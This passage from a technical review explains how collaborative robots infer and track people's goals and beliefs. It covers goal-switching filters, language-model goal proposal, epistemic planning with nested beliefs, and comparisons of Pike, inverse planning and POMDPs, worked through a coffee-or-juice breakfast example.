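The table shows the belief in coffee with and without this adjustment.

| Alice's steps so far | Fixed goal | 5% chance of switching per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 towards coffee | 80% | 80% |
| 3 towards coffee | 98.5% | 96.9% |
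| 6 towards coffee | Above 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Then 1 towards juice | 99.9% | 78% |
| Then 2 towards juice | 99.6% | 43% |
| Then 3 towards juice | 98.5% | 16% |
| Then 7 towards juice | 20% | 2% |

With the adjustment, the robot favours juice after two juice steps instead of seven. But it gains confidence more slowly, and its belief in coffee never rises above about 98.3% however long Alice keeps going, so a robot with a 1% risk limit could never act on this evidence. A single odd step also lowers its belief more. If Alice merely moves a glass out of the way, the belief drops to 78%, below the 85% at which fetching the drink becomes better than asking.

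In *GUIDER 2.0*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026) describe the same dilemma for remote-controlled robots. If the robot assumes the operator's intent is constant, its belief can get "stuck" on the first target. If it is too quick to detect a change, its assistance swings back and forth between targets. They trained a neural network to estimate from the last three seconds of motion whether the operator has just switched targets. As evidence of a switch builds up, the program discards old motion evidence faster and gives new motion up to three times its usual weight.

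The network learned from 175,000 simulated movements, in which a language model, when appropriate, chose among the available new targets. On simulated test data, it detected 96.9% of switches between places to drive to and 99.1% of switches between objects to grasp, within half a second. These rates don't show how often it raised false alarms, which would make the assistance swing. In 20 recorded episodes with a real robot arm, the new version settled on the correct target earlier than the old one 65% of the time, and 1.73 seconds earlier on average over all 20.

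### Hierarchical Intention Tracking

People's intentions often change as they work, just because they have finished one part of the job. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) built a robot that tracks such changes at several levels. In their task, a person lines up the two halves of an electrical connector at one of four places on a table, and a robot arm pushes them together. The person chooses the order of the places. Sometimes a push fails, and the person has to guide the arm back to the right place by hand.

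The robot tracks two levels of intention at once. The lower level is where the person's hand is heading: one of the four places, the tray of parts or the robot itself. The upper level is whether the person wants to work separately or to guide the robot. The levels form a tree, in which a hand moving towards the robot belongs under "guide the robot" and all the other destinations belong under "work separately". The robot combines the two by multiplication:

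P(place 2) = P(place 2, if working separately) × P(working separately)

If these are 0.6 and 0.7, for example, the probability of place 2 is 0.42. Evidence for a goal also raises the probability of the goal above it in the tree, so a hand movement that suits any of the four places makes "work separately" more likely.

Cameras follow the person's wrist, and the robot updates its belief 30 times a second. At each update, it gives the current intention a 99% chance of continuing, which implies that an intention lasts only 3.3 seconds on average. The belief can therefore change quickly, so the designers added waiting times to stop the robot from reacting to every passing movement. The robot adds a place to its list of jobs only after that place's probability has stayed above 0.8 for two seconds.

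The person can also confirm or correct the robot's guess without speaking. When the robot infers that the person wants to guide it, it moves towards their hand. The person confirms by taking hold of its arm, and the robot then lets the person move it. If the hand heads somewhere else for more than a second, the robot treats its guess as wrong and returns to its own work. A separate "verification" tree handles this check.

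Ten people used four versions of the system, six times each. One version only worked separately from the person and could not recover from failed pushes. Another did nothing unless the person guided it by hand. The other two used Hierarchical Intention Tracking (HIT), one with verification and one without.

| Version | Average time | Person's energy | Failed connections per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
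| Works separately | 103 seconds | Not applicable | 1.84 |
| Guided by hand | 64 seconds | 31.8 joules | 0 |
| HIT without verification | 171 seconds | 13.4 joules | 0 |
| HIT with verification | 167 seconds | 8.9 joules | 0 |

HIT with verification reduced people's physical effort by 72% compared with constant hand guidance, but the job took 2.6 times as long. Participants still rated it as more efficient (2.7 out of 5, against 2.0), so they may have been judging their own effort more than the time taken. They rated hand guidance as safer (4.3 against 3.7), and one said this was because the robot "wasn't moving on its own".

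The benefit of letting people correct the robot was clearest in trials where it wrongly approached someone. In those trials, people used 9.3 joules with verification and 20.5 without it. They also rated the robot's understanding of how they wanted to interact at 4.7 with verification and 3.7 without it. However, no version assumed a fixed intention, so the study doesn't measure how much the switching probability contributed.

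### Critical decision points

Instead of waiting for a new goal to show itself, a robot can steer the person towards a critical decision point, a situation in which people with different goals would do different things next. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals* measures how revealing a situation s is by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

M(s) = Σ D(π_i(a | s), π_j(a | s))

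Here π_i gives the probability of each action for a person with goal i, and D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. When Alice stands at the cupboard, she takes a mug with probability 0.88 if she wants coffee and 0.12 if she wants juice. By one common measure, the distance is 0.76. The distance is zero when she is laying out a napkin, which she would do for either drink. The robot looks a few moves ahead and chooses an action that balances progress on the task against sooner reaching a moment when the distance is large.

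### Working out which past actions still count

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, combine this kind of steering with a test for changed goals. They point out that earlier actions can still matter after the goal changes. For example, chopped vegetables are useful for both a salad and a stew. Their robot tries to separate the actions that still matter from those that don't, whereas a filter with a switching probability weakens all earlier evidence equally.

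The robot has a list of 30 recipes and a bank of different ways to make each one. Suppose a person fetches berries, switches on the blender and then puts yogurt into a glass. No recipe in the bank includes all three actions, so the robot infers that the person has changed recipes. It then looks for a set of earlier actions that fits the latest one, first leaving out the actions that occur in the fewest recipes. Without the blender, the berries and the yogurt in the glass fit a fruit parfait. The robot keeps up to three such sets, because more than one may fit.

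For each set, the robot searches three moves ahead and prefers actions that would help with many of the remaining recipes. These actions also help the robot learn the person's goal. In the model, nobody can repeat an action, so once the robot has done the steps that most recipes share, the person has to take a step that fewer recipes share.

Like Pike, the method works by elimination, so one careless action by the person can look like a change of goal. A real change can also go unnoticed while the new recipe still fits the person's earlier actions. This delay does little harm as long as the robot takes only steps that both recipes need.

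Ghose and colleagues tested the method on all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, with three kinds of simulated person. One never changed goal, another changed once, and the third changed once and made a mistake on 10% of steps. They compared the method with a Bayesian filter that allows for switching and with two methods that assume a fixed goal, one of which uses critical decision points. After a switch, their method found the new recipe sooner than the others and guessed correctly more often, with few wasted steps. Without mistakes, a pair of recipes took 28.7 steps on average, and the robot needed two to five seconds to choose each action.

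With the rival filter, the robot only observed the person, while Ghose and colleagues' method also had it choose actions that would reveal the goal. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from sorting past actions. There is also little evidence from people. In a single demonstration, one of the researchers started a berry smoothie and switched to a parfait. The robot recognised the change when the yogurt went into the glass, but with the rival filter it had trouble doing so until the last step.

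### A goal that is missing from the list

Bayes' rule compares only the goals on the robot's list. If Alice wants tea and the robot knows only about coffee and juice, it will be 92% sure of coffee once she takes a mug, because a mug is more likely if she wants coffee than if she wants juice. A high probability therefore doesn't show that the goal is right, or even that it explains the person's behaviour well.

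*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes GOOD, a program that infers a user's goals from conversation and allows for goals that are not on its list. A language model role-plays a person with each listed goal in turn, and also a person with no stated goal. GOOD uses it to estimate how likely each person would be to say what the user has just said. If the list contains cocoa and noodles and the user asks for "something refreshing", the remark fits the person with no stated goal best, so GOOD asks the language model for new candidate goals. The option with no stated goal resembles the "Error" plan that Kautz suggested, except that it has a probability and so can be weighed against the listed goals.

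Adding the option lowered GOOD's accuracy on a multiple-choice test only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.2%. In simulated shopping and household tasks, human judges did not rate the whole system's results significantly higher than those of a simpler version that acted on the conversation without listing any goals.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) applies the same idea to actions. It uses a language model to propose the goals and to estimate how likely each action is given each goal.

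### Proposing goals, then checking them

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* starts from how people seem to handle a list of possible goals that is too long to search. Someone who sees a few letters of a word thinks of likely completions, then drops those that no longer make sense. The paper's model does the same in the block game. It uses statistics about which letters tend to follow one another to propose words that complete the letters stacked so far, then checks each word by inverse planning with the Boltzmann rule.

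For example, a player puts "i" on top of "nk", and the model proposes "pink". The player then puts "t" on top of "p". "Pink" is still a natural way to complete "ink", but a player who wanted to spell it would not have covered the "p", which they needed next. Inverse planning therefore lowers the probability of "pink", and the model drops it.

The model has to correct for how easily a word comes up, or it would mistake a common suggestion for a likely goal. Each newly proposed goal therefore gets a weight:

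weight = P(goal and observed actions) ÷ Q(goal)

Q is the probability of proposing that goal. A word that the model proposes four times as often gets a quarter of the weight each time, other things being equal. After each action, the model multiplies the weights of its existing goals by the likelihood of that action and keeps only a small number of candidates.

A hundred people watched games of this kind and typed guesses, which could be any English word of three to eight letters. Between 145 and 807 words were possible, depending on the blocks. The researchers scored the overlap between each model's guesses and people's, with 1 for a perfect match. The model scored 0.35 with only two candidates at a time. Checking every possible word scored 0.31, and proposing words without checking them scored at most 0.32. The overlap between two groups of people was 0.44.

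Although the model matched people, it gave the correct word an average probability of only 15% to 18%. That average includes guesses made early in the game. A robot with so little confidence would need other evidence, such as something the person has said.

### BALI: combining speech and actions

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes BALI (Bidirectional Action-Language Inference), which infers a person's goal from both what they do and what they say. A person says something general, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and starts cooking. A language model summarises what the person has said and done, proposes dishes that fit, and scores them. If the person then fetches oats and fruit, the candidates might be fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait.

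To choose an action, the robot builds a search tree of possible next moves, with the person and the robot taking turns. The language model removes moves that don't suit the current candidates. Each remaining action a gets a score:

S(a) = Σ w_g × F_g(a) + Σ w_l × F_l(a)

F_g(a) is how relevant the action is to dish g, F_l(a) is how relevant it is to a stated preference l, and the w's are weights. Fetching fruit scores well because it suits both dishes and the preference "healthy". The robot adds up the scores along each branch, takes the first action on the best branch, and plans again after the person's next move.

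The rule for asking a question starts from entropy, a measure of how evenly the robot's belief is spread:

H = −Σ p(g) × log p(g)

Entropy, H, is zero when one goal is certain and log n when n goals are equally likely. The robot asks when H > C(t) × log n, meaning that its uncertainty, as a share of the maximum, exceeds C(t), the penalty for interrupting. After each question, C(t) falls linearly to a minimum.

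Suppose the threshold C falls from 90% to 50% of the maximum uncertainty over the six steps after a question. If the robot gives one dish a probability of 70% and three others 10% each, its uncertainty is 68% of the maximum. Three steps after its last question, the threshold is 70%, so the robot doesn't ask. One step later, the threshold is 63%, so it asks.

The robot then picks the question whose answer should reduce entropy the most. For example, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled separates oatmeal from a parfait. For simplicity, the calculation treats all answers as equally likely, even if the robot is already fairly sure that the dish is oatmeal.

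The rule for when to ask depends only on how uncertain the robot is, although the paper presents it as weighing the information gained against the burden of interruption. The rule doesn't account for how much the best question would help or whether the answer would change what the robot does next. Under a rule based on the value of information, the robot wouldn't ask about red or white sauce while both recipes still need boiling water.

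### What the questions achieved

The researchers ran 967 simulated trials in which the person was making one of 30 recipes and the robot had no list of them. "Extra steps" are those the pair took beyond what the recipe needed. Recipes averaged 22.7 steps. The last column shows how far into the interaction the robot made its last wrong guess.

| Method | Extra steps | Correct top guess | Last wrong guess |
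|---|---|---|---|
| Larger language model alone | 11.40 | 45.4% | 70% |
| Actions alone | 11.75 | 49.8% | 77% |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 56.7% | 60% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.5% | 60% |
| BALI with questions, smaller model | 4.10 | 75.2% | 6–7% |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 3.12 | 78.9% | 6–7% |

Most of the improvement came without the robot asking questions. BALI without questions named the right dish about as often as GOOD did, but wasted far fewer steps. Its top three guesses included the right dish 98% of the time, and an action that suits all three is useful whichever one the person wants, as building "ther" was in the block game.

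The robot asked about two questions per trial. Extra steps fell from 4.90 to 3.12, partly because of the larger model, so each question saved less than about 0.9 steps on average.

The two figures for accuracy with questions are hard to reconcile. If the last wrong guess came 7% of the way through, every later guess was right, so at least 93% of guesses should have been correct, but the reported figure is 78.9%. Averaging over trials can't explain the gap, because the same limit applies within each trial. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a wrong guess. Until someone explains the difference, the number of extra steps is the safer measure of what the questions achieved.

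In a second set of simulations, the robot averaged 4.90 extra steps without questions when the list of recipes was open and 1.92 when it knew all 30. When it also had a bank of ways to make each dish, the figure fell to 0.12. The method based on critical decision points, which had a similar bank but did not use what the person said, took 2.12 extra steps. The dishes were ordinary ones that a language model would know well, so the open trials don't show how BALI would perform with a family recipe or an unusual assembly job.

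Three members of the research group who had not worked on BALI tried it with a real robot arm. They announced each action aloud so the robot didn't have to recognise it by sight. One asked for "something healthy" and began a salad. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. When they answered "the bowl", it helped with the salad, but it also poured oil, which they didn't want. Another wanted a smoothie, and the robot started blending before all the ingredients were there.

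The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds per step, which would add up to about five minutes over an average recipe. BALI also assumes that the person keeps the same goal throughout.

### New goals during the task

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumptions that goals stay fixed and are listed in advance. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and a language model proposes new goals as the scene changes. For instance, once the person opens the oven, putting food into it becomes a likely goal. The robot weighs each goal by how closely the joystick movements match the motion that goal would require.

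The robot caps every goal's probability at 95%, which is another way to keep a belief from getting stuck. In the coffee and juice example, this cap would let the belief in coffee fall from 95% to 54% after two juice steps and 23% after three. If the person's movements point away from every goal on the list, the robot stops helping and leaves the person in full control. Even when the robot is confident, its motion makes up only 10% of the combined command, so the person can easily override a wrong guess.

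Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks. They succeeded about as often and took about as long as when they steered the arm unaided, but spent less of that time using the joystick. Eleven of the 12 preferred the system to the alternatives. One alternative also used a language model to guess goals, but took over the whole movement once it had settled on a goal. Users complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

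To decide when it has enough candidates, the robot estimates how likely the next proposal is to be one it has already seen:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed only once ÷ all proposals)

It stops at 95% coverage, which would mean one such goal among 20 proposals. But coverage measures only the range of goals the language model tends to generate. If the person wants something the model would never generate, coverage can reach 100% while the right goal is still missing. The person then depends on the robot detecting that nothing on its list fits.

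## When human and robot disagree about which plans are possible

When a person does something the robot didn't expect, they may have a different goal, or they may be wrong about how the task works. Zhang and Williams illustrate this with a version of the drink task in which the robot fetches a mug or a glass and its partner, Alice, supplies coffee or orange juice. Coffee has to go with the mug and juice with the glass. Suppose the robot has fetched the mug and Alice reaches for the juice. If she has decided against coffee, the robot should get her a glass. If she thinks any container will do, it may only need to tell her the rule.

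Pike rules out such mistakes by assuming that the plans are common knowledge, meaning that both partners know which plans are acceptable, each knows that the other knows, and so on. This assumption is reasonable for a team that has trained together. It fails when the partners have learned different conventions, or when one finds a problem that the other hasn't noticed.

Common knowledge requires more than each partner knowing the rule. Suppose Alice and the robot both know that coffee needs the mug, but Alice thinks the robot doesn't know this. She waits for it to fetch a container so that she can choose a drink to match. If the robot is waiting for her to choose a drink, neither of them acts.

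Zhang and Williams describe three situations that call for different responses:

| Alice's situation | What the robot can do |
|---|---|
| She thinks any container goes with any drink | Wait for her to take a drink, then fetch the matching container; explain the rule; or announce that they are making coffee and fetch the mug |
| She has chosen a drink, but the robot doesn't know which | Wait for her to take it, or ask |
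| She has taken the juice, unaware that the robot can't reach the glass | Explain the problem and say that the task has failed |

Asking which drink she wants would help only when her choice is what the robot doesn't know.

### Worlds and nested beliefs

Zhang and Williams's program, Epistemic Pike (EPike), stores several versions of the task, which logicians call possible worlds. Each world contains a set of constraints like Pike's. If Alice doesn't know the rule about containers, the robot needs a "rule" world, where coffee must go with the mug and juice with the glass, and a "no-rule" world, where any pairing works.

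EPike also records how plausible each partner finds each world. A partner believes whatever is true in all the worlds they find most plausible. Here the robot considers only the rule world possible, while Alice finds the no-rule world more plausible. The robot therefore believes that putting juice in a mug would make the task fail. It also has a nested belief, meaning a belief about someone else's belief, that Alice believes it would work.

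The order of plausibility contains no probabilities. It specifies what a partner will believe if new evidence rules out the world they currently favour.

Each physical action adds a constraint to every world. After the robot fetches the mug, only coffee is possible in the rule world, but both drinks are still possible in the no-rule world. EPike assumes that people act only in ways they believe can succeed, so if Alice takes the juice, she can't believe the rule applies. The robot can conclude this even if it previously thought she knew the rule, as long as its model includes a less plausible world in which she doesn't. By then, however, no plan that includes both the mug and the juice can succeed, so the robot does better to anticipate her mistake.

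### How an explanation removes a world

Suppose the robot tells Alice that coffee has to go with the mug. EPike treats this as an announcement of what the robot believes. In the no-rule world, the robot wouldn't believe this and couldn't have announced it, because EPike doesn't allow partners to lie. EPike therefore deletes that world. Only the rule world is left, so Alice now believes the rule.

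This works because, in the no-rule world, the robot knows there is no rule. If Alice thinks the robot may be mistaken, the model needs another world, in which there is no rule but the robot believes there is one. The explanation doesn't remove that world, and if Alice finds it more plausible than the rule world, she will still think any container will do. Whoever sets up the model therefore decides in advance whether Alice will trust the explanation.

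If the robot instead announces an intent, such as that they are making coffee, EPike adds "coffee" to both worlds. Alice can then choose the right drink without learning anything about mugs.

### Choosing between acting, waiting and talking

EPike chooses its next move by tree search, simulating the next three physical actions. To predict Alice's move, it works out which actions look best given what she believes, then scores them by what would actually happen. A simulation scores 1 if the task succeeds or is still possible after three actions, and 0 if it fails. When the robot is unsure which world is true, it uses the worst score across the possible worlds.

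EPike lowers the score when the robot talks, multiplying it by 0.9 for an explanation or a question and by 0.85 for an announcement of intent. Any action that contradicts the partner's beliefs scores 0, so the robot has to explain it before taking it.

If Alice doesn't know the rule, these scoring rules give the robot's possible first moves the following values:

| Robot's first move | If Alice can take a drink first | If the container must come first |
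|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 |
| Explain the rule | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Announce coffee | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fetch the mug without saying anything | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Fetching the mug scores 0.7, the average of two outcomes that EPike treats as equally likely. If the robot then moves first, its best action is to explain the rule, which is worth 0.9. If Alice moves first, she picks a drink at random, which is worth 0.5.

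When Alice can go first, her mistake does no harm, so the robot doesn't have to correct her. It should wait and fetch whichever container matches her drink. When the container has to come first, the robot should explain. In general, if an explanation would guarantee success, the robot gives one only when acting silently would score below 0.9.

### Tests with pairs of software agents

Zhang and Williams tested EPike with pairs of software agents and no human participants. Both agents in a pair ran either EPike or Pike. Zhang and Williams wrote their own version of Pike, which lacks some features of the original, such as scheduling. It works like EPike but assumes that its partner shares all its beliefs, so the comparison directly tests this common-knowledge assumption.

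The hand-made tasks included search and rescue, breakfast and word puzzles, and the researchers ran each one 20 times. They also generated random tasks of different sizes in which the agents disagreed about up to three constraints.

On the random tasks, EPike always had a lower failure rate than Pike, and a higher success rate when it had enough time to search. Some EPike runs neither succeeded nor failed because both agents stopped acting. This could happen when the search ran out of time, when an agent wrongly expected its partner to move, or when an agent concluded that nothing would work, for instance because its partner wouldn't believe an explanation. The researchers suggest letting EPike take its next-best action after a long wait.

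EPike also slowed down as tasks grew, and especially as the agents disagreed about more constraints. Each disputed constraint can double the number of versions of the task, so three disputed constraints could produce eight versions. When the agents agreed about everything, EPike took only slightly longer than Pike.

Pairing EPike with itself probably made coordination easier than pairing it with a person would have. Each agent's partner reasoned much as the agent expected and could also give its own explanations.

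### Whether people believe the correction

An experiment with a real robot suggests that people can be much harder to convince. In *Can You Handle The Truth?*, Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) had 98 people work with Pepper, a humanoid robot, to find three coloured balls in a given order. Participants first watched an experimenter put each ball in a box. While they were out of the room filling in a questionnaire, the experimenter swapped two of the balls.

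When participants were mistaken about where a ball was, the robot pointed out the mistake to 50 of them and went along with it for the other 48. Only eight of the 50 accepted the correction. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the two groups.

This was a hard test for the robot, because participants had seen the balls go into the boxes and were not supposed to open them to check. But if Alice were as hard to convince, and chose at random when unconvinced, explaining the rule would raise her chance of picking the right drink only from 50% to 58%. Announcing coffee might work better, since she could agree to coffee without believing anything new about mugs.

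### Missing what the robot has done

EPike assumes that both partners see every action and disagree only about constraints. But someone who knows the constraints can still miss an action their partner has taken.

In an example from *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023), a person leaves the kitchen to fetch pasta while the robot turns on the stove, salts the water and cleans the counter. When the person comes back, they can see that the stove is on but not that the water is salted, so they may add salt again. The robot can tell them about the salt, or plan to add it only once they are back and can watch. It doesn't need to mention the counter, which doesn't affect the pasta.

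The planner keeps separate records of what is true and what the person believes. It updates the second record when the person acts, watches the robot act or enters a room where they can see the result. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) describes an earlier version, which treats a false belief as relevant if it would change what the person can do next or what their action would achieve. The robot then communicates the fewest facts needed to remove that effect, even when acting on the false belief would be harmless.

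The researchers tested this version on the pasta task and a box-packing task, using 512 starting situations. Beliefs differed in 87.5% of them. In those situations, an older planner, which assumed that people always knew what the robot had done, succeeded only 21.8% of the time on average. Some of its plans had the person waiting for the robot to add salt that was already in the water. The new planner always found a valid plan, and about 62% of its plans included telling the person something. The researchers judged the plans against the planner's own model of the person, so the results don't show whether real people would notice and infer the same things.

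These planners assume the person holds one definite belief about each fact, even though someone returning to the kitchen may be unsure. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) represents that uncertainty with possible worlds. In its example, a person and a robot sort cubes from two tables into two boxes, one box for each table. The person goes to the other table for a white cube, and the robot puts a red one in box 1.

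As far as the person knows, the red cube could now be on the table, in the robot's hand or in either box. When they return, they can see that it isn't on the table or in the robot's hand. If the boxes are opaque, the cube could still be in either one, so the person doesn't know where to put the white cube. The robot can wait for a question or say that box 2 is empty. If it has another cube for the same box, it can wait to put that cube in until the person is watching, which reveals the right box without speech.

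The robot works out this plan before the task begins, and the time needed grows quickly with the number of cubes and the number of actions the robot might take unseen:

| Cubes | Most actions the robot can take unseen | Most worlds at once | Planning time with opaque boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 3.5 hours |

Shekhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method for short, face-to-face tasks. They had tested an earlier planner with people but had not finished evaluating this one.

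### Misconceptions missing from the model

EPike can correct a misconception only if its model includes that misconception. Zhang and Williams assume that the true situation, including what the person believes, is among the worlds the robot starts with. Suppose Alice thinks the mugs are dirty, but the robot considers only the rule and no-rule worlds. She may refuse coffee, and explaining which container goes with which drink won't help. This resembles the problem of a goal missing from the robot's list, but a list of misconceptions may need to be longer because a person can be wrong about the same task in many ways.

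TARS, a later system for coordinating whole teams, has the same limitation. According to MIT's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration*, it chooses among possible beliefs it has been given, and the researchers hope to use machine learning to generate new ones during a task. *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans* (Zhang, 2024) describes how TARS maintains probabilities for what team members believe, without needing them to see all of one another's actions. Much like Riker, it intervenes only when the risk of failure exceeds a set limit.

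A robot can find some human misconceptions without a list of possible ones. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot estimates where a person thinks household objects are and compares this with where it believes they are. A language model picks out the differences that matter for what the person is doing, and the robot tells the person about them. This method is better suited to mistakes about where a cup is than to mistakes about a rule, because a rule has no location to compare.

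The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a person's false belief until the belief stops them from making progress. When David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot gets it from the fridge. Waiting works well here because David loses only a little time, but a robot that waited in the pasta task could let the person salt the water twice.

In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that the robot knows the person's mental model. Their wheelchair-mounted robot arm instead starts from a question, such as why it can't pick up the greenish cup. A language model checks whether the robot knows that kind of object, whether the action is already possible, whether the robot has located the object and whether some condition is blocking the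 action. The first mismatch it finds becomes the explanation.

The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot updates its record. This helps when the robot's sensors are wrong, but it can introduce a new error if the user is mistaken. The procedure depends on the user noticing a problem and asking about it. If Alice thinks any container will do, she has no reason to ask why the robot brought a mug.

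## Where the approaches give different answers

When Alice wants coffee and takes a mug, all four approaches lead the robot to fetch the coffee grounds. They can differ when she makes a mistake, runs late or does nothing. Some of these differences come from the mathematics, and others from what the designer has told the robot.

### How the approaches relate

Constraint-based recognition only distinguishes possible plans from impossible ones. After Alice takes the mug, a probabilistic robot gives coffee 92% and juice 8%. If it kept every drink above zero and discarded the numbers, it would have an answer like Pike's, that both drinks are possible. The probabilities can't be recovered from that list. A probabilistic model can also include Pike's strict rule against juice in a mug if the designer gives that combination an infinite cost, which makes its probability zero.

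A very high beta gives wasteful actions almost zero probability, so a single detour can rule out the person's real goal, as it did in Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method.

Comparing plan costs and inverse planning both score a goal by how well a planner pursuing it would account for the person's actions. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), both usually consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. For Alice's choice between a mug and a glass, their formulas are identical:

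e^(−4β) ÷ (e^(−4β) + e^(−6β)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × (4 − 6)))

The left side is the Boltzmann rule, and the right side is Ramírez and Geffner's formula. The results differ as soon as Alice has a third option. Suppose she could also make coffee in a travel cup, at a cost of 5. With beta at 1, the probabilities of her taking each container for coffee are:

| Container | Cost | Comparing plan costs | Boltzmann rule |
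|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 4 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Travel cup | 5 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Glass | 6 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Ramírez and Geffner's formula compares each container only with the best alternative, so the probabilities needn't add up to 1. This matters little when the robot ranks goals after the event, but it prevents the formula from directly forecasting which container Alice will take.

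Over a longer sequence of choices, the two methods can favour different goals. Suppose goals A and B are equally likely at first. If the person wants A, their first choice wastes 3 units of effort and each later choice saves 1 unit. None of the choices affects their effort if they want B.

| Choices observed | Belief in A, comparing plan costs | Belief in A, Boltzmann rule |
|---|---|---|
| The wasteful one | 9% | 9% |
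| Seven more | 9% | 58% |
| Ten more | 9% | 81% |

Ramírez and Geffner's formula never stops counting the early mistake against A, whereas under the Boltzmann rule the later choices eventually outweigh it.

The Boltzmann answer is better if people make each choice independently. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from descriptions in ordinary language, multiplies the probabilities of separate steps in this way. Its designers say this allows for unsystematic mistakes. But if the person is following a routine, ten steps may reflect a single decision, and a robot that counts them separately will be too confident.

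A POMDP is a different kind of method because it chooses actions and needs a separate source for its human model. That model can come from the Boltzmann rule or from recordings of people. Ramírez and Geffner's formula can supply the robot's current belief, but a designer would have to adjust it to predict the person's next action, and the robot needs that prediction to work out the value of waiting. Pike's list of possible plans would need probabilities, or a rule such as Epistemic Pike's, which judges an action by its worst result across the possible worlds.

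### A mug taken by mistake

Suppose Alice wants juice but absent-mindedly takes a mug. If the plan forbids juice in a mug, Pike wrongly fetches the coffee grounds. Robots that compare plan costs or use the Boltzmann rule make the same mistake because they assign coffee a probability of 92%. The POMDP robot does too, because 92% is above its 85% threshold.

The approaches respond differently if Alice then starts towards the fridge. If she is ten times as likely to do this when she wants juice as when she wants coffee, the POMDP's probability that she wants coffee falls to 53%, and the robot asks her what she wants. Pike has already ruled out juice, so it can only report a failure once she departs from the plan.

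Allowing juice in a mug would leave Pike to choose arbitrarily between the drinks. If its choice is no better than tossing a coin, it will be wrong on half the mornings when she takes a mug, compared with 8% under the strict rule. Riker avoids this by using probabilities, and the limited-search model from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can also help explain why someone made a mistake.

### A habit that favours one plan

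After Alice takes a glass, both cereal and a bagel are still possible, although she has cereal on 97.5% of juice mornings. Pike may bring cream cheese, and its constraints would then imply that she is having a bagel. A robot that uses her past breakfasts fetches the milk. Under the scoring used for the drinks, asking her would gain only 0.5 points and carry a 3-point penalty.

Inverse planning doesn't help here unless someone also supplies her habits. A glass goes equally well with either food, so a robot that starts with equal priors still gives each food a 50% probability after she takes the glass. The prior determines the result in this case, whichever probabilistic method the robot uses.

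Levine and Williams suggest that Pike could rank its options by how much flexibility each would leave. That wouldn't settle the choice between milk and cream cheese, since each leaves one possible breakfast. At the start of the morning, Pike would rank fetching juice, which leaves two breakfasts, above fetching coffee grounds, which leaves one, even though Alice usually has coffee. Their more promising suggestion is to combine Pike with a program by Mirsky and colleagues that asks the person questions chosen to narrow down the possible plans.

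### Too late for coffee

Now suppose four of Alice's seven minutes pass before she takes anything. In Levine and Williams's plan, getting a mug takes at least half a minute, making coffee at least three minutes and pouring it at least half a minute. Coffee therefore needs at least four minutes, but she has only three left. Pike tracks the latest time at which each action can happen under each set of choices, so it rules out coffee and fetches the juice.

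A probabilistic robot without a clock still assigns coffee a probability of 60%. If it uses a POMDP, it asks Alice, and if she hasn't noticed the time, she may say coffee and be late for work. A designer can fix this by using a planner that handles deadlines or including time in the POMDP's states, as Broz and colleagues did for lifts and traffic, but both fixes make planning slower.

Pike's answer can also mislead, because a deadline limits what Alice can do but doesn't change what she wants. If there is a 30% chance that she hasn't noticed the time, there is an 18% chance that she still wants coffee. The robot would do better to tell her the time than to ask which drink she wants. Epistemic Pike can represent her mistake about the deadline if someone has included it among the possible worlds.

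### A camera that mistakes a glass for a mug

If Alice takes a glass and the camera reports a mug, Pike permanently rules out juice because it treats the report as fact. A probabilistic robot can do better only if its model allows for camera errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model does this by giving each recorded fact about the scene some chance of being wrong.

With a camera that is right 90% of the time, a report of a mug raises the belief in coffee to 86% instead of 92%. Fetching the grounds is then only slightly better than asking. The POMDP can also calculate the value of a second look. If the camera's errors are independent, looking again improves the expected result by about 0.8 points, so the robot should do it if the penalty for the delay is smaller than that. If the camera then reported a glass, the two reports would cancel out, the belief would return to 60%, and the robot would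 ask.

The calculation fails if a reflection causes the same camera error each time. A designer using Pike could require several matching reports before passing one on, but this too would help only with errors that don't repeat.

### Both partners wait

Alice may be waiting to see what the robot brings while the robot waits to see which container she takes. Pike acts as soon as the plan and its constraints allow, so it breaks the deadlock if the robot may choose first. If the plan requires the robot to wait for Alice, nothing happens until a deadline passes and Pike reports a failure. Levine and Williams mention Chaski, an earlier program for running team plans, which can infer that a partner is stuck and give tasks to others.

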